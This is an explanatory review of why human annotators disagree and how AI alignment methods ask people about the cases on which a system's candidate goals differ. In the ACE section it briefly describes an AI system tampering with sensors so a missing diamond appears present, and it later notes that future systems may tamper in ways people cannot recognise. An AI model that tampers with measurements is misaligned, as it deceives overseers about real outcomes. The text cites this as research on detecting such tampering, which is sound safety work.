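Researchers find out how much of a disagreement comes from the procedure by giving people the same items and changing one thing about the task. They have changed how often a kind of item appears, what people think the labels are for, what people are asked, and which answers they can give. Combining several people's labels into one can also change the result, even if the individual labels stay the same.

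### When a category becomes rare

Items with conflicting features are usually rare in a collection, and rarity alone can affect how people judge them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people often miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage check in which people missed targets about four times as often when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports a similar effect among radiologists, who missed 12% of the cancers when they read 100 selected cases in one session and 30% when researchers slipped the cases into a clinic's normal work, one or two a week.

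*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

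People can also miss a target because they stop looking or stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. An annotator whose mind wanders may never notice an item's second cue.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout for one group, but that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots for the other group, who began to accept shades as blue they had earlier rejected. Students also broadened their idea of a threatening face when such faces became rare, and of an unethical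 research proposal when most proposals were harmless. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports a related result, that an excess of thin bodies changed which weights people judged normal for women.

Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift. Neither did asking them to stay consistent, even with a $10 prize for the five most consistent students. The prize did reduce the effect by about 30% on the scale of the researchers' statistical model.

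Feedback seems to explain much of the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers judged the dots both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. When blue dots became rare, the same workers narrowed the category "blue" if they got feedback and broadened it if they didn't.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep behaving as they did before, but that what they monitor depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes" to more doubtful items. With feedback, they notice their mistakes. Suppose someone misjudges 20% of blue dots and 20% of the others. In a batch of 100 dots, half of them blue, they wrongly reject ten blue dots and wrongly accept ten others. If only ten are blue, they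 wrongly reject two and wrongly accept 18, so the obvious correction is to say "yes" less often.

In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, people used a medical image-labelling app to classify skin lesions as cancers or harmless moles. When cancers were rare, they too became stricter about calling a lesion cancer if they received feedback, but without feedback their threshold hardly moved.

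| Experiment | People recruited | Share of targets | Category with feedback | Category without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levari and colleagues, first dot experiment | 22 | 50%, then 6% | – | Broader |
| Lyu and colleagues, dots | 60 | 50%, then 10% | Narrower | Broader |
| Lyu and colleagues, rounded and bumpy shapes | 48 | 50%, then 10% | Narrower | Broader only if this part came first |
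| Wolfe, skin lesions | 803 | 50% or 20% | Narrower | No significant change |

Caruso and colleagues describe other recent experiments, on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which withholding feedback removed the bias against rare targets but did not reliably reverse it. The evidence that people narrow a rare category when they get feedback is therefore stronger than the evidence that they broaden it when they don't.

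Suppose annotators have to mark pictures in which a face and a word conflict, and such pictures are rare. They would probably miss some doubtful conflicts if they got feedback on every answer, but without feedback they might start marking ordinary pictures just because the smile is faint. These experiments don't directly predict what happens when annotators are asked only to label the mood, because they are then not looking for conflicts. A long run of matching pictures would still give them little reason to check both cues.

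In the threshold model of categorization, rarity moves the threshold for saying yes. If the threshold falls by half a standard deviation, the share of people who say yes rises from 50% to 69% for an item that used to divide them evenly, but only from 98% to 99% for an item two standard deviations above the old threshold. Rarity should therefore affect borderline items most. Recruiting more annotators would not correct the shift if all their thresholds move in the same direction.

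A practice session can also affect later answers. Wolfe found that people became stricter about calling something cancer after a batch with feedback in which cancers were rare, and more lenient after one in which cancers were common. The effect did not fade by the second half of the next batch, and the delay between batches made no significant difference. Batches without feedback had little or no effect on later ones. Annotators who practise on a balanced set with feedback may therefore start the real work with a threshold that suits the practice set.

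Feedback can also bring people into agreement. Crowd workers in the dot experiment drew the line between blue and not blue in different places without feedback, but in much the same place with it, because they had learned the experimenters' arbitrary line. Task owners can give such feedback on items with conflicting features only if they have already decided how those items should be labelled.

Efforts to stop people from missing rare targets have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback helped, but this also made people report more targets that weren't there.

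### What the labels are for

If people disagree because each imagines a different use for the labels, stating the use should reduce disagreement. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) tested this in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, using the import-tax and shop-catalogue purposes described earlier. Three groups of 20 Chicago students judged 24 items in each of eight categories, then did so again three to four weeks later.

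| Instructions | Answers that differed from the majority | Answers repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| No purpose | 18.6% | 90% |
| Put things where people would expect them | 17.1% | 91% |
| Classify for a regulation, tax or research budget | 18.0% | 89% |

The experiment would very probably have detected a five-point improvement in either measure, but it could have missed a smaller one. To make sure people took the purpose seriously, Hampton and colleagues had 40 more students explain the task aloud and spend a minute planning it. Disagreement in the regulation group rose to 21%, compared with 17% in the group that put things where people would expect them. This may be because the students thought harder and came up with different rules.

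One purpose did make answers more consistent. Students who classified tools for a department store's stock list disagreed with the majority 17% of the time, compared with 24% for students without a purpose, and they repeated 90% of their answers instead of 87%. Students with the same purpose were also less likely to call a telephone or a dishwasher furniture. They seem to have sorted the items by picturing the departments of a real shop, whereas students given the purpose of "a fair regulation" had to invent their own way of sorting.

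Hampton and colleagues avoided purposes that favoured a particular feature. They describe an unpublished study in which Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks used such purposes. Braisby and Franks asked people whether "egg" was an appropriate word for items whose features conflict, such as a chocolate Easter egg, which has the shape but not the substance of an egg, and a scrambled egg, which has the substance but not the shape. People gave more weight to appearance when they took a sculptor's point of view than when they took a biologist's. They also gave it more weight when they imagined talking to a four-year-old than when they imagined talking to an adult learning the language.

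A purpose can therefore change the label of an item whose features conflict if it implies which feature matters. It has much less effect on a borderline item such as a rug, because knowing that the answer will affect taxes doesn't help people decide what counts as furniture.

### Whether a feature is present or a rule is broken

People can answer two questions differently even when both depend on exactly the same facts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group of crowd workers, who did not see the code, said whether each feature was present in an item. If a worker said yes to any feature, the researchers recorded a violation. Another group read the code and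 said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged each item.

People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than people who judged the features. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than eight points for clothing and comments. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, which is no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The groups differed significantly on 63% of the meals whose features people had disagreed about.

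Part of the gap may come from combining three answers. If a worker wrongly sees each of three absent features 5% of the time, independently, the researchers would record a false violation 14% of the time. But people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people who judged the rule selected features afterwards to justify their decision, so someone who had just said that a dog was allowed had a reason not to call it large.

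Missing context does not fully explain the gap between feature judgments and rule judgments, which remained in all four settings when a third group judged the features with context. This group was told, for example, that the dogs should not be out of place in small indoor spaces. Their answers about dogs and meals did not differ significantly from those of people who judged the features without context. In MIT's *Study*, a news article about the research, Balagopalan suggests that people are more lenient when they judge violations but says that the team did not test why.

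If leniency is the reason, the two groups may have seen the same dog the same way but thought that a ban required a clearer case. Each group's answers can then be reliable for the question it was asked. Problems arise when a task owner collects one kind of answer and uses it as the other. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on the feature labels predicted too many violations.

### Changing one's mind while labelling

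Annotators often have to settle what a category means as they work. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. For example, someone sorting spam may label every advertisement as spam, then come across a newsletter the recipient asked for and decide that only unwanted advertisements count. The earlier labels still follow the old rule.

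When an annotator changes rules partway through a task, the change can look like random error. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pictures, 50 of which show a face and a word that conflict, and switches from judging the face to judging the word halfway through. About 25 of the conflicting pictures will be labelled by the face and 25 by the word. If every annotator sees the pictures in a different order and switches at a different time, their disagreements will be scattered over all 50. Researchers would need a record of the order to see that each annotator had followed a clear rule at every point. Earlier examples can also influence people who haven't adopted a new rule, as happens with philosophical cases.

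Kulesza and colleagues developed a tool that helps people organize items as they label, so they can see and revise earlier decisions. In five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, they examined how concepts change and whether the tool helps. People labelled more consistently with the tool than with ordinary labelling. In slides about the work, Amershi (2016) reports that people also preferred the tool, and that its groups record decisions that single labels would not.

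When crowd workers do the labelling, the task owner isn't there to notice items the guidelines don't cover. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue in *Revolt* that even simple concepts need guidelines that are often too laborious to write in full. Screening out careless workers does not solve this problem, because careful workers can interpret incomplete guidelines differently.

Revolt uses workers' disagreements to find gaps in the labelling rules. Workers first label the items without detailed guidelines. Where they disagree, they explain their labels and sort the disputed items into groups of similar cases. The task owner then decides how to label each group. For the pictures of faces and words, one group might be smiling faces with the word SAD, which the task owner could label with a single decision. Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but it cost more than ordinary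 crowd labelling.

Revolt misses cases that all the workers misinterpret in the same way. If everyone judges the face when the owner wants them to judge the word, there is no disagreement to investigate, so the owner also has to inspect some items on which the workers agree. Park (2024) tested another tool, DynamicLabels, which lets crowd workers propose their own labels. In a study with 16 participants, the workers' suggestions drew attention to conflicts and unusual cases that the designers of a label set could have overlooked.

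### Which answers people can give

Extra answer options can show whether a forced choice is hiding people's judgments, as one did for the hybrid animals that people judged to be neither kind. In Le and colleagues' test of generated pictures, about 15% of the answers for edited captions must have been "both" or "neither", which a forced choice would not have allowed.

People don't always use a middle option when they have one. In the third experiment by Hampton and colleagues, 40 students rated items on a seven-step scale from "not at all" in the category to "completely" in it. Even for items of middling typicality, they chose a step between these two only 25% to 30% of the time. Five students never did. Much of the disagreement over borderline items is therefore between people willing to give a definite answer, and an "unsure" button would not remove it.

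The usefulness of an extra answer option also depends on its wording. "Unsure" could mean that the picture is blurred, that both labels fit, that neither fits or that the instructions don't say which cue counts. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) asked dermatologists to diagnose 270 pictures of skin lesions and gave them a list of conditions, an "Other" option for uncertain cases and a box for comments. Without the comments, an answer of "Other" could have come from a doctor who suspected an unlisted condition or from one who couldn't decide between two listed ones.

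### Experts and discussion

Experts often know more about the intended label. For example, linguists recovered far more of the HANS answers than crowd workers did. But expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of rarity. In Wolfe's experiment, medical students were better than other groups at telling cancers from moles, but rarity and feedback moved their thresholds just as far as the other groups'.

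Experts' judgments can also depend on their profession. Hampton and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Douglas Medin and co-workers in which taxonomists, landscape gardeners and park maintenance staff sorted trees by similarity. Members of each profession relied on features that mattered in their own work, and the three professions grouped the trees very differently. Annotators from a single profession could therefore agree with each other but still not give the label that the task owner wants.

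Discussion helps most when one annotator has noticed something that the others can check, such as the grammar of the sentence about the actors and the professors. People who use different criteria can agree on one by talking, but another group might settle on a different one. Researchers need to collect the labels before the discussion starts to learn how much people agree on their own. Working in pairs does not guarantee better answers either. Wolfe and colleagues had people search in pairs as one of the seven changes they tried, and the pairs did not find more rare targets.

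### Combining several labels

A majority vote works well when annotators make independent mistakes. Suppose five annotators label the mood of 1,000 pictures. In 50 of these, a word conflicts with the face, and the task owner wants the label to follow the word. Each annotator independently presses the wrong key 10% of the time. In the second row of the table, four of the five also think they are supposed to judge the face.

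| On the 50 conflicting pictures | Average annotator is wrong | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five judge the word | 10% | 1% |
| Four judge the face and one judges the word | 74% | 95% |

Voting removes nearly all the slips in the first row, but in the second row it also removes the slips and the dissenting votes that would have given the intended label. The majority would still be right on about 94% of the 1,000 pictures, so the problem would be hard to see in the overall accuracy.

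In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to give better annotators more influence without knowing the correct labels. Their method starts with provisional labels, such as majority votes, and estimates how often each annotator confuses one label with another. It then uses those error rates to work out more probable labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. If there are two equally common labels and an annotator is right with probability a on both, that annotator's vote gets the weight

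weight = log(a / (1 − a))

When votes are weighted by each annotator's estimated accuracy, one annotator who is right 95% of the time outvotes seven who are right 60% of the time. This can rescue a correct label when most workers are careless, but it makes the problem worse when most of them misread the task in the same way. If four annotators judge the face in each picture and a fifth correctly judges the word, then, apart from careless errors, the four agree with the majority on all 1,000 pictures and the fifth agrees on 950. The method would estimate that the four never make mistakes and that the fifth is wrong 5% of the time, so it would give the least weight to the only annotator who understood the task.

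The votes alone are not evidence that the four annotators misread the task. The task owner can check by adding test pictures with known labels. These must include pictures whose features conflict, because all five annotators would pass a test made up only of smiles marked HAPPY.

Suggestions from an AI system can turn separate mistakes into shared ones. Suppose the five annotators all understand the task and are each wrong 10% of the time when they work alone, but each accepts the system's suggestion unchecked 40% of the time. On ordinary pictures, where the system is right, the majority is wrong 0.2% of the time. On conflicting pictures that the system gets wrong, each annotator is wrong 46% of the time, and the majority is wrong 43% of the time.

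People and AI systems can also make the same mistakes independently. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* attributes such mistakes on skin lesions to ambiguity in the pictures. The dermatologists each had more than 20 years of experience, and none of them saw the recorded diagnoses. An AI check would not catch those mistakes. In the example with the five annotators, though, the task owner could reduce the majority's error rate on the conflicting pictures from 43% to about 1% by collecting the annotators' answers before showing them the suggestion.

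## Asking people about the cases on which an AI system's possible goals differ

Task owners usually collect labels and then train a system on them. Some AI researchers propose also finding the inputs for which the training data don't determine the right answer, and asking a person about those. These inputs have conflicting features, so the plan depends on how reliably people label them.

The HappyFaces images show why this step may be necessary. The word and the expression always match in the labelled pictures, so a smile detector and a word reader both fit them perfectly, and more pictures of the same kind would never distinguish between the two. If these are the only candidates, a person can choose between them by labelling a smiling face marked SAD.

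A contrastive query is a question about an example that two candidate goals or rules label differently. A wrong answer to one does far more damage than an ordinary labelling error. If a system is going to sort 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of which have conflicting features, a wrong answer to a contrastive query can lead it to mislabel all 1,000, whereas an ordinary error affects only one label.

HappyFaces, built by the company Aligned AI, tests only whether an algorithm can find both candidate features. The algorithm gets the labelled pictures and a set of unlabelled ones, some of which conflict, and has to produce one classifier for faces and one for words. The score averages both tasks over the four combinations of face and word. Two classifiers that both read the word would score 75%, because they would always be right about the word and right about the face half the time. Only a score above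 75% suggests that the algorithm has found both features. The makers knew what each picture showed, so they didn't need to ask people to label it.

### From ambiguous inductions to concept extrapolation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, described the general problem as one of ambiguous inductions. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates it with an old fable about a neural network trained to detect tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A person shown the same photographs might have noticed several possible meanings and asked which one was intended.

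Reliable answers help only if the query separates the intended concept from the alternatives, and the fable also shows how a query can fail to do this. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label, often the ones closest to the boundary of the concept it has learned so far. If that concept is brightness, the algorithm might show the user random fields of pixels at middling brightness. The user doesn't know what these are for and labels them "not tanks", so the system learns that a picture must be quite bright to count as a tank. The labels are correct, and other people would surely agree with them, but they only refine the wrong concept.

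Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop training from human feedback, also treated the problem as one of active learning. He was concerned with powerful predictors that nobody can inspect to see which rule they have learned.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a moderately sophisticated system could already predict what a person would say about an unfamiliar picture, so the difficulty would be making the system act on that prediction. The reply is that a system may still be learning what a "user" is or what users want, so we can't assume it knows what they would say.

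Stuart Armstrong calls the wider task concept extrapolation. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) define it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* as producing a classifier that reproduces a desired human concept on new data, given labels only for the old data. When several concepts give the same labels on all the old data, those labels can't determine which concept to extend. Daniels and colleagues therefore aim first to produce one classifier per concept, so that a person can choose among them by labelling a few examples.

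### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced a two-stage method of this kind, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their running example is a set of photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The method also needs unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the classifier, including some of cows on sand.

The first stage trains one neural network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Training minimizes the sum

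error on labelled pictures + λ₁ × dependence between heads + λ₂ × imbalance of each head's labels

The first term makes every head fit the labelled photographs. The second is the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how well one head's answer predicts another's. Rewarding opposite answers would not be enough, because a head could use the same feature as another head and reverse the label. The third term discourages a head from calling nearly everything a cow. If training succeeds, one head classifies photographs by the animal and the other by the background.

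In the second stage, the researchers rank the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree, obtain labels for the top few and keep the head that matches the most labels. If there are two heads and they disagree on all of these pictures, each label counts in favour of one of them.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no training pictures of birds in the wrong setting. An ordinary classifier got 7% right on the group of birds it handled worst, and DivDis got 82%. With labels for four pictures from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128.

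All these labels came from existing datasets. The researchers "asked" about a bird by looking up its recorded label, so the result shows how few correct answers the method needs but not how often people would give them. If each answer had independently had a 95% chance of matching the intended label, the method would have picked the right head from four answers about 99% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the chance had been 65%, it would have picked the right head only 72% of the time from four answers and 89% of the time from 16, the usual number in the experiments.

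The paper also gives a formula for how many randomly chosen labels are enough:

labels = 2 × (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

N is the number of heads, δ is the acceptable risk of choosing the wrong one, and Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the runner-up. The formula assumes correct labels. If people are right with probability a and their errors are random, the measured gap shrinks to 2a − 1 times its true size, and the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1 / (2a − 1)². This is about 1.2 times as many labels at 95% accuracy and 11 times as many at 65%.

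Some queries also require an expert. In a collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. Choosing between that classifier and one that detects the collapse itself requires somebody to judge an untreated patient's X-ray, which most crowd workers couldn't do. DivDis slightly improved performance on patients without drains, from 0.717 to 0.737 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

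Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose a head without labelling any conflicting example, using software that highlights the part of a picture each head relies on. They demonstrated this on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, where one head's highlights fell on the digit and the other's on the vehicle. A HappyFaces user could look at the highlights on an ordinary smile marked HAPPY and pick the classifier that relies on the mouth. The method would work less well for the tanks, because brightness is a property of the whole picture.

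### Disagreeing only where it matters

DivDis works best when the heads' features are unrelated in the unlabelled pictures. With two equally common moods, face and word would then conflict in about half of the pictures. If they conflict in only 100 of 1,000 pictures, two unrelated heads would still disagree on about 500, so at least 400 of their disagreements would be on pictures whose face and word match. Labelling one of those pictures would not show whether the task owner cared about faces or words.

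ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues developed, encourages disagreement more selectively. The researchers set a minimum for the share of unlabelled pictures that they expect to have conflicting features. During training, the algorithm finds the pictures on which its two heads are already most likely to disagree, up to that share. It then trains one head to predict "happy" and the other "sad" more confidently, only on those pictures.

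Across six collections of images and text, a version of ACE set for 10% conflicting examples did best when 10% of the new examples conflicted, and a version set for 50% did best when at least half did. The 50% version did poorly when conflicts were rarer than that, so a developer needs some idea of how common conflicts are. ACE's loss on held-out data can help estimate this, but the researchers already knew the true share when they chose their rule for interpreting the loss.

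Nobody answered a query in these tests either. The researchers used the correct test labels to match each head to a concept. They also warn that heads can fit the training data but differ on unrelated features. If a query were based on such a difference, a person could answer it correctly without choosing the intended concept, as with the pixel fields.

In one application, the researchers could choose between heads without asking anyone. An AI system may tamper with measurements so that a bad outcome looks good, for example by making sensors report that a diamond is still in its vault. One head might learn whether the diamond is there and the other whether the sensors report it. In the test data, the system never tampered when the outcome was actually good, so whenever the heads disagreed, the head that predicted "no diamond" was correct. A person looking at the sensor readings would probably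 have chosen the other head. A rival method that also compared separate measurements of each outcome scored highest on both test collections.

### Inventing a case to ask about

DivDis and ACE need unlabelled data that already contain conflicts. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generate hypothetical accidents and dilemmas, because real ones may be too rare or too dangerous to collect. Their method, ReQueST, trains a reward model to predict how a person would score an AI agent's behaviour.

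They illustrate the idea with a runaway trolley. In the training cases, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. Someone who wants the fewest deaths and someone who refuses to divert harm onto a bystander would score these cases alike. The informative query has some people on the other track but more on the current one. This example is only an illustration, and nobody labelled it. Someone who did might have no settled answer. People who judged similar dilemmas twice sometimes reversed their answers within a week.

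ReQueST starts by learning from recorded behaviour how situations in the environment usually begin and develop. It then searches for a short sequence of events, τ, that maximizes

usefulness(τ) + λ × log probability(τ)

The user labels each step of the sequence as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model is trained on these labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The usefulness score has four versions. The first favours sequences that several copies of the reward model rate differently, the second those they rate very high, the third those they rate very low, and the fourth those unlike anything the user has labelled before. Only the first version directly targets contrastive queries.

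The weight λ determines how much realism counts. Suppose a bizarre scene has a usefulness of 3 and a log probability of −10, while a more ordinary scene has a usefulness of 1 and a log probability of −2. When λ is 0, the bizarre scene scores 3 and the ordinary one scores 1. When λ is 0.5, the bizarre scene scores −2 and the ordinary one scores 0. Reddy and colleagues warn that a λ of 0 can produce queries that users can't understand, and that a high λ can keep the search from reaching interesting hypotheticals.

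The best value of λ varied across their three tests. An intermediate value worked best for recognizing handwritten digits, and 0 worked best for finding a way around a trap on a flat map. In a car-racing game, the search produced incomprehensible sequences even when λ was high, so the researchers had to start each sequence from a real scene and constrain how it developed.

These settings are weak evidence of what would suit people, because all the users were simulated. The simulated user on the map knew exactly where the trap was, and the one for digits was a program that classified each image according to the most similar labelled examples. Neither could be confused by a strange picture as a person might be. A person would presumably need more realistic queries, even if each was less informative in theory.

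On the map, the queries chosen for disagreement gathered at the edges of the goal and the trap. At that stage, the user is making a borderline judgment about exactly where one region ends, rather than choosing between different goals. The simulated user made such judgments perfectly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a real user could stop once the queries the model is uncertain about are also ambiguous to the user.

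### ReQueST with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for a simulator. One contractor then spent eight hours scoring 500 simulated video clips, and one spent two hours scoring 200 more.

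For each clip, the contractor drew a curve showing how good the agent's behaviour was from moment to moment. According to the instructions, the curve should rise as the agent approached the nearest visible apple and fall below zero near an unsafe place.

The trained agent ate an average of two of the three apples. In the arena with the edge, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than with a standard method, and all of them were mistakes contractors made while exploring. People can therefore score invented behaviour well enough to train a competent agent, at least when the simulated video is clear and they know the scoring rule.

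However, the experiment did not test contrastive queries, because no clips were chosen for being cases on which two possible goals differed. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 showed behaviour that the reward model scored as very good or very bad. Each round used a single contractor, so the experiment also could not measure agreement between people. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognize an unsafe situation, but note that future systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognize.

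### Training on the cases that separate two goals

Another approach is to train an AI agent on situations where the intended goal and other possible goals call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one training maze in a thousand, a mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so ordinary training may never correct the mistake.

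Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent has the most regret, meaning its score falls furthest short of the best possible score. For a mouse that ignores cheese, these are the mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that an agent which keeps its worst regret close to the minimum will pursue the true goal almost optimally in any of the available mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the proof assumes a reliable reward in exactly those mazes. They add that, in practice, rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and they leave methods for handling that uncertainty to future work.

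If people supply the rewards, the assumption matters a lot. Suppose raters see a mouse walk to the empty corner, think this was the task, and reward it. A mouse that goes to the cheese then has high regret by the raters' scores, so the method would concentrate on these mazes and train the mouse to go to the corner instead.

### Questions that people can answer

A question can separate two goals in theory and still be too hard for a person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the best, a question that splits the range in half rules out the most possibilities. The robot might therefore ask whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the user can't see the difference.

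A popular method for choosing questions, volume removal, rates them by how many possible preferences the answer should eliminate. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical movements get the highest possible rating under this method, although the answer would be a coin toss. They instead choose the question with the largest

information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the person's goal were known

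The first term is small when everyone would give the same answer, as with the easy kidney choices, and the second is large when even someone whose goal is known would be unsure of the answer. The best questions make people with different goals disagree while each person is sure of their own answer.

The researchers tested this with 15 people in two simulations (driving and throwing objects into baskets) and with 12 people and a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. In all three settings, people found the information-based questions significantly easier. In both simulations, they could tell the options apart more often, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

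The study measured how easy the questions were and how much people liked the result, but not whether they would give the same answers again. An easy question can also produce a misleading answer. Someone who judges by the face will find it very easy to label a smiling face marked SAD, even if the task owner wants labels based on the word. The formula avoids questions that are hard to decide, but it can't detect when people confidently misunderstand the task.

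A robot could reduce such misunderstandings by telling people what it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested this with 12 people who taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The participants knew that the robot had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and avoid both a laptop and people. The robot had learned one of these requirements poorly. In one condition, it only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first showed the movement it would currently make. In a third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop.

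After watching the robot move, people often misidentified what it had failed to learn. When the robot named the feature it had failed to learn, they overwhelmingly said they concentrated on it. The robot's learned goal improved only after these explanations. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible performance, the average change was +0.021 after explanations, −0.016 after the robot showed its movement and −0.018 without guidance.

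Part of this advantage came from how the researchers analysed the demonstrations. When people knew which feature was uncertain, the learning algorithm gave that feature more weight in their new demonstrations. Without the extra weight, the explanation group's average was −0.017. When every group's demonstrations got the extra weight, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

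The participants gave demonstrations rather than labels, and the explanation always named the right feature because the researchers had set it. Still, the participants' reports suggest that people often miss the point of a case when they see only the case itself. The equivalent for HappyFaces would be to show the smile marked SAD and ask, "Should I go by the face or the word?" The task owner could answer that even if the picture alone was confusing. But a developer would first have to find out what the two classifiers rely on and put it into words.

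| Work | How the method chooses cases | Who supplied the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Strongest disagreement between classifiers | Existing labels |
| Daniels and colleagues | Disagreement on a limited share of new examples | Existing labels, used to match classifiers to concepts |
| Reddy and colleagues | Invented behaviour, some of it disputed by reward models | Simulated users |
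| Rahtz and colleagues | Invented behaviour, first random and then expected to be very good or bad | Paid contractors |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Largest shortfall from the best possible score | A reward assumed to be reliable |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Most information per question | Simulated users, then 15 and 12 people |
| Merker and colleagues | Features that varied widely in earlier demonstrations (fixed in advance for the user study) | Simulated users, then 12 people who gave demonstrations |

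### What one label is worth

The information formula also shows how much the reliability of an answer matters. Take two equally likely goals that give a picture opposite labels, and a person who gives the intended label with probability a. Before the answer there is one bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin toss. The label is then worth

bits = 1 + a × log₂ a + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

A label that is right 95% of the time provides 0.71 bits of information, while one that is right 65% of the time provides only 0.07. Because the goals were equally likely at the start, the confidence a single label gives in the goal it supports equals the label's accuracy. One label that is right 95% of the time is therefore enough for 95% confidence.

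With less reliable labels, a developer can keep asking until one goal has a sufficient lead. If the labels are independent, a vote for each goal cancels out, so only the lead counts:

odds in favour of the leading goal = (a / (1 − a))^lead

If each label has a 65% chance of being right, each vote added to a goal's lead multiplies the odds that it is the right goal by 1.86. A lead of four votes gives odds of about 12 to 1, or 92% confidence, and a lead of five gives 22 to 1, or almost 96%. If labeling stops when either goal leads by five votes, the right goal wins about 95.7% of the time. Its final lead therefore averages about 4.6 votes, counting a loss as −5. That lead grows by an average of 0.3 votes per label (0.65 − 0.35), so the process takes about 15 labels on average (4.6 / 0.3).

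| Chance that a label is right | Bits per label | Lead needed for 95% confidence | Labels needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3 | 5 |
| 65% | 0.07 | 5 | 15 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 15 | 136 |

If people's errors were independent, mediocre reliability would make contrastive queries slower but still practical. Even 15 labels would take little work compared with labeling a large dataset, and they would determine which rule applies to every other picture.

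The labels have to come from different people, because someone who always judges by the face adds no information after the first answer. It is also better to use different pictures, because if the word in one picture is illegible, everyone asked about that picture will have the same problem.

### When most people share another reading

The calculation fails if most people understand the task differently from its owner. Suppose the owner wants the word, but 65% of people go by the face, so each new person has only a 35% chance of giving the intended label. A developer who assumes 65% accuracy and waits for a lead of five will still need about 15 labels on average, but will settle on the wrong goal about 96% of the time and report 96% confidence in it. As with any majority vote, collecting more labels doesn't correct an error that most people share, and it makes the wrong answer look more certain.

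A developer who allows for the possibility that most people lean away from the intended reading can never become very confident from votes alone. If there is a 90% chance that people lean towards the intended reading by 65 to 35, and a 10% chance that they lean the other way by the same margin, a lead of five votes justifies about 87% confidence. Thousands more labels would bring that close to 90% but no higher, because the developer would learn what most people think but not whether the owner agrees.

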